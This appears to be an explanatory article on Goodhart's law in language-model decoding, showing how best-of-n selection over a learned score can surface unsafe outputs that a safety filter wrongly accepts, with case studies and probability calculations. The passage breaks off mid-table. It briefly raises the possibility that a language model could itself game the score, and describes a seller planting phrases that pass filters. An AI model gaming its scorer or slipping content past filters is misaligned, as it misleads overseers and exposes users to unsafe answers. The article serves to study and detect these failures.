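# Goodhart's law in language-model decoding: how selecting for a learned score can exploit the errors of a safety filter

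## Scores, filters and Goodhart's law in text generation

Many language-model systems generate several texts for each request, discard those that a safety filter flags as unsafe, and return the one with the highest quality score. The filter and the score are both learned models, and both make mistakes. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target. In text generation, choosing the highest-scoring text favors texts that the score overrates, and these may include the few unsafe ones that the filter missed.

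Suppose a user asks a health assistant how much paracetamol she can take alongside a cold remedy. The base model, meaning the language model before any scoring or filtering, writes 100 complete answers, called candidates. They differ because the model draws each next word at random from the probabilities it has computed. The filter estimates the probability that each candidate is safe, and the system drops every candidate below a fixed threshold. Perhaps 90 remain. A second learned model scores these, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. If the filter had rejected all 100, the system would have abstained, meaning it would have returned a fallback such as a refusal. One of the 90 could still be dangerous. Many cold remedies already contain paracetamol, and a fluent, friendly answer that overlooks this could lead her to take a double dose.

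Without the filter, the procedure is called best-of-n. It draws n candidates independently, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. It needs only samples from the base model and a way to score them. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that it often matches more compute-intensive methods that retrain the model. With the filter, it becomes filtered best-of-n, which Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) call "constrained Best-of-N" in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They built such a system from public models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each prompt, Llama Guard 3 filtered them at a threshold of 0.95, and a reward model named Beaver ranked the rest. Drawing more candidates is attractive because it raises the highest score and makes the system abstain less often.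 When they used ShieldGemma as the filter and gave the system adversarial prompts, it abstained 14.2% of the time with one candidate and 1.3% of the time with 256.

### What the score learns, and where it errs

The score stands in for true quality, which designers care about but cannot compute. Papers often call the score a proxy reward and the model that produces it a reward model. Developers usually train the reward model on comparisons, because people find it easier and more reliable to compare two answers than to rate one, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Most commonly, according to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), they sample several responses from one base model and have a human annotator, a reward model or a model acting as judge pick a better and a worse one.

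The training is a form of logistic regression. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

and training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Equal scores predict an even split among judges, and a lead of 2 points predicts a win 88% of the time. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

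Every reward model is imperfect, according to Khalaf and colleagues, because good labels are scarce and goals such as helpfulness are hard to turn into a number. Labels can also mislead, as when labellers choose options that only appear to match what they want (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). For a system that searches for high-scoring outputs, the coverage of the training data probably matters more. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes that a reward model is accurate on the outputs the base model typically produces, because it was trained on outputs like these. A moderate error on one output in a thousand hardly changes the average error, but it can change which output a system selects when it searches a thousand for the highest score.

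Accuracy on a benchmark of comparisons therefore only weakly predicts how well a score selects outputs. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of reward models for images and text, retraining on checked outputs of the model in use improved the choice of captions but lowered benchmark accuracy.

### What the filter learns, and where it errs

Developers train a filter on texts that annotators have labelled, and a vote often decides the label. For *Bielik Guard* (2026), a set of Polish-language safety classifiers, the developers treated safety as a matter of social consensus and assigned a text to a harmful category if at least 60% of its annotators put it there.

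A different group of annotators gives different labels. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares fresh human judgements of prompts with the original labels in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. The two agreed on 72.5% of the prompts. The annotators judged 15.2% harmful that the dataset had labelled safe, and 12.3% safe that it had labelled harmful. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for adversarial prompts, which wrap a harmful request in innocent framing (18.7%, against 7.0% for other prompts). *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines disagreements between language models that act as annotators. Some arise because a model misapplies the task, for instance by rating the prompt instead of the response. Others arise because the policy leaves a question open, such as how to label a harmful request inside a hypothetical story, or because the annotators'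 values differ.

Part of a filter's measured error is thus error in the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent mistakes to ambiguous or debatable labels. But a filter trained on such labels will still pass some texts that violate whichever standard its operator adopts.

A false acceptance is an unsafe output that the filter accepts, and a false rejection is a safe output that it rejects. The literature uses "false positive" for both. Wachi and colleagues count safe as the positive class, so their false positive is an unsafe text that the filter accepts. In *GLiGuard*, and in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, a false positive is a harmless text that the classifier blocks. *TRACE* also notes that too many false rejections make a system annoying to use, while too many false acceptances expose users to unsafe content. The two errors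 differ even more in filtered best-of-n. When the filter wrongly rejects one safe answer out of 100, others usually remain to take its place, but a falsely accepted answer stays in the pool and is selected if it scores highest.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, which Gao and colleagues quote, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it. In their initial setup, someone who cannot observe the goal keeps only the states in which a metric exceeds a threshold, which creates selection pressure. In decoding, selection pressure is how strongly a method shifts probability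 from the base model's usual outputs to high-scoring ones. In best-of-n, it grows with n.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. The score equals true quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. The highest-scoring of 100 answers about paracetamol is probably good, but noise probably raised its score too. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) for each unit of score. If both have equal variance and a mean of zero, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to exceed what the item is worth. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, a high-scoring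 answer tends to be worse than its score suggests, but it still has a higher expected quality than a lower-scoring one.

That reassurance fails in extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches outputs unlike those the score was trained on. Gao and colleagues use length as their example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, even beyond the point where more words help. The longest of five candidates may be a thorough answer, but selecting the longest from five thousand may produce a ramble. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the difference between these first two kinds to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and regards the extremal kind as harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most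 of the fall in true quality that they measured under heavy selection.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Informative answers tend to be long, so long answers may score well. An operator who notices this and instructs the model to write at length will get longer answers that are no more informative. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that a revised prompt in a production system raised the pass rate that an automated judge gave for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt had the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Plain best-of-n alters no candidate, so by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions it cannot cause this kind of failure. Gao and colleagues use the label more loosely and apply it to a search that returns long answers because the reward model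 scores length as if it caused quality. Under the stricter definitions, that is a regressional or extremal failure, and an operator who only selects among candidates can rule out causal Goodhart.

The adversarial kind involves a second party with aims of its own. For example, the health assistant might consult web pages before it answers, and a seller of supplements might fill a page with reassuring phrases that tend to pass filters and raise scores. Candidates that borrow from the page would then rank well, to the seller's benefit. The second party could also be the language model itself. Gao and colleagues set this possibility aside in 2022 because the GPT-3-series models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies. They thought later systems might well be capable of them, and warned that their results could then no longer hold. Their judgement about the GPT-3 series should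 therefore not be applied to current models.

### Selection without intent

The regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law require only a rule that keeps high-scoring outputs. The base model needs no information about the score, and the code that picks the highest-scoring output contains none about where the score is wrong. According to Wahi, favoring high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on the evaluator's mistakes.

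The damage from an imperfect score depends on which outputs it overrates. If a score is too high by the same constant for every answer, it ranks the answers exactly as true quality would, and best-of-n still returns the best one. Wahi uses this case to show that an imperfect score need not lead to a decline.

Suppose that 1% of the outputs a filter accepts are unsafe, a share called the contamination. A system that returns an accepted output at random will return an unsafe one 1% of the time, however many candidates it draws. Now suppose that the system instead collects 100 accepted candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

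Unsafe outputs might all score higher than safe ones, perhaps because they are more specific and specific answers score higher. The system then returns an unsafe output whenever at least one of the 100 candidates is unsafe. Each candidate is safe with probability 0.99, so all 100 are safe with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the system returns an unsafe output about 63% of the time. If every unsafe output instead scores below every safe one, the system returns an unsafe output only when all 100 candidates are unsafe, which has probability 0.01^100, practically zero. If the score is unrelated to safety, each candidate is equally likely to score highest, and the probability of an unsafe output stays at 1%.

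| Accepted candidates | Unsafe outputs all score higher | Score unrelated to safety | Unsafe outputs all score lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 500 | 99% | 1% | practically 0 |

The filter is identical in all three columns, so testing it alone would give the same error rate each time. The rise from 1% to 63% is amplification, the part of the risk that comes from ranking. Wachi and colleagues use the term "safety hacking" for when the system returns an output that passes the learned filter but violates the true safety criterion. They get the same 63% and 99%, but they count every candidate drawn, including those the filter rejects, so their 1% is a share of all draws. If the 1% is instead a share of accepted candidates, and the filter accepts 40% of what the base model writes, 100 draws yield about 40 accepted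 candidates and the worst case falls to 33%.

Real scores seldom separate safe from unsafe outputs so cleanly, and with many candidates the result depends on whether safe or unsafe outputs get the very highest scores. Selection can still favor safe outputs when the separation is less clean. Wachi and colleagues simulated a system in which 2.5% of accepted outputs were unsafe. The unsafe outputs had lower true quality than the safe ones, and the score's errors were no more spread out for them. By 32 candidates, the system had stopped returning unsafe outputs.

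### Selecting on a score and training against it

Developers can use the same score to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely on later prompts. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, so selecting an output for one prompt does not affect the model's outputs on later prompts.

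Best-of-n can return only outputs that the base model has written. If a trick for fooling the score turns up in one output in a million, 100 candidates will include it about once in ten thousand requests. But training that produces the trick and rewards it can teach the model to use it routinely. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much farther from its starting point than best-of-n did, because each training step builds on the previous one while best-of-n searches close to the initial model.

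Keeping the weights fixed does not prevent selection from exploiting errors that are already common enough to sample, such as the 1% above. It does make the fault easier to reverse, because an operator can reduce n or replace the score without retraining. Some adaptation can still build up outside the weights. Wahi points to tuned selection settings and revised judge prompts, which carry information about past scores into later requests.

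## Cases in which searching harder made the output worse

The five cases below come from translation, mathematics, toxicity reduction and programming. In each, researchers searched harder for outputs that scored well or passed a check, then used a better measure and found a problem that the score or check had missed. Most of the original experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones, so their percentages are out of date. The experiments are still useful because they show what kinds of error occurred and how the researchers noticed them.

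### The most probable translation is often empty

In 2019, machine translation systems usually looked for the translation that their model considered most probable. The model gives each next word a probability, and the probability of a translation is the product of these. There are too many possible translations to try them all, so systems used beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the n most probable partial ones at each step. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, and one would expect translations to improve when it misses less often.

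Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this with an algorithm that always finds the translation the model rates most probable. A translation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so adding a word can only lower it. The algorithm can therefore drop a partial translation, and all its continuations, once it is less probable than the best complete translation found so far. They translated 2,169 English news sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which counts word overlap with a human translation.

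| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | Length relative to human translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most probable next word) | 73.6% | 0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search had produced good translations partly because it failed to find the empty one. Quality also began to fall well before the search became exact. In one English–German experiment in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaked at a beam size of 10, then fell at larger sizes as translations became too short.

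An example with invented numbers shows the cause. If a correct translation has 30 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would score higher, although random sampling would almost never produce it. The problem is worst for long sentences, and the empty translation scored highest for nearly all those above 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). The score did not capture adequacy, meaning whether a translation conveys everything in the source.

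Simple fixes helped only partly. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many came out barely longer than that. Dividing the log-probability by the length restored normal lengths, but on the roughly half of the sentences used for this test, exact search still scored 36.4 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. When they fixed the length to match the human translation's, exact search reached 37.9. The score therefore ranked translations of equal length quite well, and the harmful errors came from comparing translations of different lengths.

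A larger and more carefully tuned model in the same study had this problem less often, but still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of sentences. These figures should not be applied to current language models. Best-of-n would also rarely sample an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 unless n were in the thousands.

### Wrong solutions with high verifier scores

A score trained on correctness is a safer target than raw probability, up to a point. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. For each of 7,500 school-level word problems, they sampled 100 solutions from a language model and labelled a solution correct if its final answer was correct. Some labels were wrong because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right number.

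On new problems, the system sampled many solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score. With 100 candidates, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial" solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighed the benefits of search. No second party was trying to exploit the score, so this is not adversarial Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

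Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly, because a verifier much smaller than the model that wrote the solutions still ranked them well. Accuracy improved when they let several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. It probably helps because one wrong solution with an unusually high score no longer decides the answer.

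Later work used the verifier while solutions were still being written. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examines beam search, in which the system writes several possible next steps for each partial solution, keeps the partial solutions with the highest verifier scores, and continues from those. On Cobbe and colleagues' word problems and on MATH, a harder set, beam search beat plain repeated sampling when the number of solutions was small but did worse when it was large. The gap was wider on harder problems and on problems unlike the training data.

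The comparison used coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct, so errors in picking the final answer cannot explain the result. The verifier must have dropped correct lines of reasoning or kept too many variants of wrong ones. A verifier error halfway through a solution does more damage than one at the end, because dropping a partial solution also removes every complete solution that could have continued from it.

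In work from 2026, accuracy still rises and then falls as selection gets heavier. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n with up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and compared the chosen answers with known solutions. They focused on the reward model OASST because it outperformed two newer reward models of similar size, which showed the same pattern.

| Problem set | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
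|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues' word problems) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues then ignored the score and picked the most typical answer. To measure typicality, they trained a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, and treated answers with large prediction errors as unusual. On BigBench-Hard, picking the most typical of 512 answers gave 22.1% accuracy, against 1.7% for picking the highest-scoring one. Under regressional Goodhart, the highest-scoring answer would still be better on average than a typical one, so this result points to extremal Goodhart. Yu and colleagues also note that reward models tend to give high scores to certain formatting and surface patterns that may not accompany correct reasoning.

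The language model and the reward models in this experiment were small. The results show that the decline still occurs, but an operator with a stronger verifier cannot use them to predict the value of n at which accuracy will start to fall.

### Fluent translations with the wrong numbers

Translation researchers have largely moved from word overlap to learned metrics, which agree better with human ratings. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used search to find errors missed by COMET, one of the best-known learned metrics. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a model generates many translations of a sentence (100 in this study), and a metric scores each one against all the others as though they were human references. The system returns the translation with the highest average score.

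Amrhein and Sennrich read the chosen translations and noticed errors in numbers and names. In one German sentence, a musician left his band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980. In several such cases, most of the 100 candidates had the correct number or name. Amrhein and Sennrich then checked all the numbers in about 2,000 sentences, translating in both directions between German and English.

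| Metric that chose the translation | Numbers translated wrongly |
|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 4.4% |
| chrF++ (mainly character overlap) | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The newer version of COMET did much worse than the older one, so an operator cannot assume that a newer metric is a safer target.

To find the reason, Amrhein and Sennrich took a human translation, changed one detail, and recorded how far its score fell. Changing an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.232 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing a number by only 0.037. The scores of two good human translations of the same German sentence typically differed by 0.111. A wrong number thus affected the score less than an ordinary difference in wording, so a candidate with the wrong year could easily be selected for its style.

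COMET had looked more reliable in an earlier test, the 2021 metrics competition, where it mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers. The two translations differed only in those numbers, so even a tiny penalty for the error decided which scored higher. Candidates in a real search differ in many ways, and those other differences easily outweigh a tiny penalty.

Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 added examples in which they had deliberately damaged numbers and names and lowered the scores. The retrained metric chose translations with fewer such errors, but in each test the better of the two overlap metrics still chose translations that preserved numbers and names more accurately. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers too similarly for this kind of retraining to separate them.

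Many translation systems now use learned metrics to choose their output, which also makes them harder to evaluate. In 2025, the organisers of the annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) published a provisional ranking based on automatic metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that select their translations with such metrics, and said that a ranking by human judges would replace it. They did not estimate how large this bias was.

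*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that its "contrastive reranking" agreed much better with human judgements than more standard ways of selecting translations by a quality score. This is a team's claim about its own method, but it is indirect evidence that the gap between metrics and human judgement persists and that the standard methods left considerable room for improvement.

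### Toxicity classifiers and text by or about minorities

A toxicity classifier resembles a safety filter more than a quality score, and both kinds of error it makes can do harm. Two studies from 2021 used such classifiers to make language models less offensive. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its simplest method sampled ten continuations of a prompt and returned the one a classifier rated least toxic. Two other methods, PPLM and GeDi, steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote.

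In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a model write up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. They also tried PPLM and removing toxic documents from the training data. They measured the results with a second classifier, the Perspective API, which was built for online comments, and then with human raters.

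By the automatic measure, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt would count as toxic was 44% without the methods, 5% with the output filter alone, and 1% with all the methods together. Human raters agreed that average toxicity had fallen, but they judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective after strong mitigation to be harmless. A filter that used this score would therefore have rejected harmless texts. For example, Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style beer and 0.95 to an advertisement for lessons in double bass and bassoon.

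The share of wrong flags should rise as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, about 9% of its flags are wrong. If only 0.1% are toxic, about 92% of the same classifier's flags are wrong. Pushing the automatic score even lower would then mostly remove harmless text.

These errors disproportionately affected text about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of such continuations after Welbl and colleagues strictly filtered the training data. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

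Xu and colleagues found a similar effect on the language model, measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. Stronger steering did more damage. GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was originally about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English, and almost 400 times under the strongest GeDi setting. Crowdworkers also found that all the detoxified models, including the one that only filtered its outputs, strayed from the topic more often after prompts in African-American English.

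Xu and colleagues trace these errors to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minority groups with toxicity. Human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues support this account. When they prompted their original model with tweets, Perspective flagged toxic continuations more often after African-American English than after White-aligned English (72% against 59% of prompts, with 25 continuations each), but human raters found nearly equal toxicity.

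Researchers often check a model by its loss, which measures how poorly it predicts each token of real text, but this check can miss the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter has at least a probability ε of accepting any given document, filtering can raise the loss on a document of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. For a document of 500 tokens and an ε of one in 100 million, the limit is about 0.04, compared with a loss of about 2.4 for their unfiltered model. A filter could therefore suppress almost every text about female actors and leave the loss nearly unchanged.

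The evidence about false acceptances is less direct. With the output filter on, 31% of toxic prompts still led to at least one continuation in 25 that Perspective scored as toxic. The filter may have accepted some of these by mistake. Perspective may have misjudged others, or the filter may have rejected all four candidates and the system, which could not abstain, returned the least toxic. Xu and colleagues similarly found that choosing among ten continuations of a toxic prompt helped little, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless one.

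A filter can also accept harmful text because its definition of harm is too narrow. Welbl and colleagues mention incorrect medical information as an example of harm that the usual definitions of toxicity leave out. A toxicity filter would probably accept a dangerous answer about paracetamol if it was polite.

*Paved with True Intents* found that disputed labels are still common in newer safety data for prompts, but this does not show that current filters repeat the errors of 2021. To find out whether a particular filter does, an operator would have to test it on its users' dialects and topics.

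### Programs that pass weak tests

Tests cover only some inputs, though running code seems a more reliable check than asking a learned model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when a system keeps writing programs until one passes the tests in HumanEval or MBPP, two collections of small programming tasks. They then ran the passing programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. A program that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones was a false acceptance. One program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

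The experiment shows the effect of repeated sampling on a filter alone, because no score ranks the programs. The share of wrong programs among those returned rose with the number of attempts. Each attempt is independent, so on any one task a passing program is no more likely to be wrong on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Stroebl and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of tasks. The system solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where false acceptances are more common.

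An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 tasks are easy and the first attempt always solves them. On the other 20, one attempt in 50 passes, and half of the passing programs are wrong. With one attempt per task, about 0.2% of the returned programs are wrong. With up to 200 attempts per task, the system returns a program for almost every hard task, and about 10% of all returned programs are wrong.

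Whether extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and counted no program as 0. With a penalty of 4, returning a passing program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even though they did not penalize the use of computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. For some models, including Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose slowly, and more attempts remained worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference between models.

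Weaker models produced more incorrect programs that passed the tests. Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several models, this limit was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. Newer models also face this limit wherever the tests are incomplete, though it should be higher for better models if the pattern holds. These experiments used tests written by people. Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens with tests written by language models, which can also reject correct programs.

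### Signs that the search has gone too far

An operator cannot detect the failure by watching the score that the decoder uses. Adding candidates can raise the highest score but never lower it, so the average winning score rises with the number of candidates, n, whether or not the outputs improve. The operator needs a second measure of quality, plotted with the score against n for the same prompts. A score that keeps rising while the second measure levels off is an early warning.

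The measure used for evaluation must not share the errors of the measure used for selection. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed their false acceptances if they had evaluated programs with the same tests they used to select them. Using a different model is not always enough. Welbl and colleagues filtered with one toxicity classifier and evaluated with another, but they needed human raters to find out how many of the remaining flags were wrong. Even a small set of outputs checked by people can therefore be more informative than a large automatic evaluation with a related model.

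An average quality score can also hide rare but serious errors. A translation with the wrong year may still read well and raise the average. Operators should separately count the errors that matter most in their application, such as wrong doses in a health assistant, and break the counts down by topic and dialect.

Another warning sign is a surface feature shared by the winning outputs. An operator can look for one by comparing winners with randomly chosen candidates for the same prompts. Comparing lengths would have revealed the empty translations at once, and the programs that passed only the weak tests tended to break naming and formatting rules more often than correct ones. An operator can also compare the texts that a filter rejects with those it accepts, and may find that a word such as "gay" is far more common among the rejected texts.

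A feature shared by the winning outputs is only a reason to investigate, because longer or better-formatted answers may really be better. Amrhein and Sennrich's method can help settle the question. The operator changes one detail in a good output, such as a number, and compares the drop in score with the score difference between two equally good outputs. If the drop is smaller, selection will often fail to filter out that kind of error. Operators should also inspect winners at a larger n than they plan to use, since errors that selection favours are usually easier to find there.

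## Predicting when a higher score stops meaning a better output

Warning signs show up only after someone has run the search and checked its results. But one can use fairly simple mathematics to predict beforehand how far selection can shift a system's outputs, and which kinds of error allow quality to keep rising with the score. The simplest case is best-of-n with one score and no filter.

### How strongly best-of-n favors high scores

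For a given prompt, let u be the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than a particular output. An output at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model writes. Assume that no two outputs tie. The winner among n candidates lies below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of winners at u:

$$\frac{d}{du}\,u^n = n\,u^{n-1}$$

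The base model's density is 1 at every u, so n·u^(n−1) is the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output. With 16 candidates, the highest-scoring output becomes 16 times as likely and the median output about 2,000 times less likely. Only outputs above the 83rd percentile become more likely, and with 256 candidates that threshold rises to the 98th percentile.

The factor depends only on an output's rank, not on the size of its score.

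The same reasoning limits how common a rare fault can become. Suppose the base model gives a certain piece of bad advice with probability p. Best-of-n can return that advice only if at least one candidate contains it, so the probability of returning it is at most

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This cap holds for any score, however bad. Best-of-n reaches the cap when every output with the fault outscores every output without it, as in the earlier example where the fault rate rose from 1% to 63%. When n·p is small, the cap is close to n·p, so doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the worst-case rate.

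To describe the whole shift with one number, researchers use the KL divergence. It is the average, over the outputs that the new method returns, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed. For best-of-n, that logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible probability of a 1-in-1,000 fault |
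|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | practically 100% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above treats u as continuous, so it does not hold when the same output appears more than once among the candidates.

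If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence for n candidates by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For paragraphs of free text, δ is usually tiny. If δ is one in 100 million, the error with 256 candidates is at most about 0.001 nats. For yes-or-no answers or short numbers, the formula can greatly overstate the divergence.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal risk

Best-of-n and a retrained model aren't necessarily equally aggressive when they are equally far from the base model in KL divergence. A hypothetical model that learns to open every answer with a greeting it used to write once in 1,000 answers moves 6.9 nats, farther than best-of-1,000, though its answers may be no better or worse. Another that learns to give a dangerous answer once in 20 times instead of once in 1,000 moves only 0.15 nats.

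Gao and colleagues made this argument in general terms and also measured the difference. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement and the same later decline. KL grew roughly with log n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between score and quality and later reached a higher peak in quality.

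Distance also doesn't show where the score is wrong. Wahi points out that a method can move far from the starting point in a direction where the evaluator remains accurate, or stay close and concentrate on an error that was already nearby. KL is therefore useful for tracking one method as its setting changes, but a poor basis for choosing between methods.

### Independent noise slows improvement but does not reverse it

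Whether selection pressure helps depends on how the score's errors relate to quality, so knowing the amount of pressure isn't enough to predict it. In regressional Goodhart, the score is quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are both standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), an output's expected quality is again half its score.

| Candidates | Mean score of the winner | Mean quality of the winner | Mean quality if the score were perfect |
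|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and quality widens at every step, from 1.09 to 2.29, but quality keeps rising too. A growing gap therefore does not prove that a system has searched too many candidates. The noise still wastes computation, because selecting with a perfect score would take only about 16 candidates to reach the quality that the noisy score reaches with 100.

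More noise shrinks the gain from selection but doesn't turn it into a loss. With nine times the noise variance, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs still has a mean quality of 0.79. Gao and colleagues found that quality fell under heavy selection, and concluded that independent normal noise could not be the whole explanation.

### When errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed noise has a thin upper tail, so huge errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when huge errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises.

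In the next table, quality is always standard normal and independent of the noise, and only the noise distribution changes. Laplace noise has a tail that shrinks exponentially, which puts it at the border between light and heavy tails. Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed. At large values, doubling the threshold makes an error above it only about eight times rarer.

| Score of an output | Expected quality, normal noise | Expected quality, Laplace noise | Expected quality, Student's t noise |
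|---|---|---|---|
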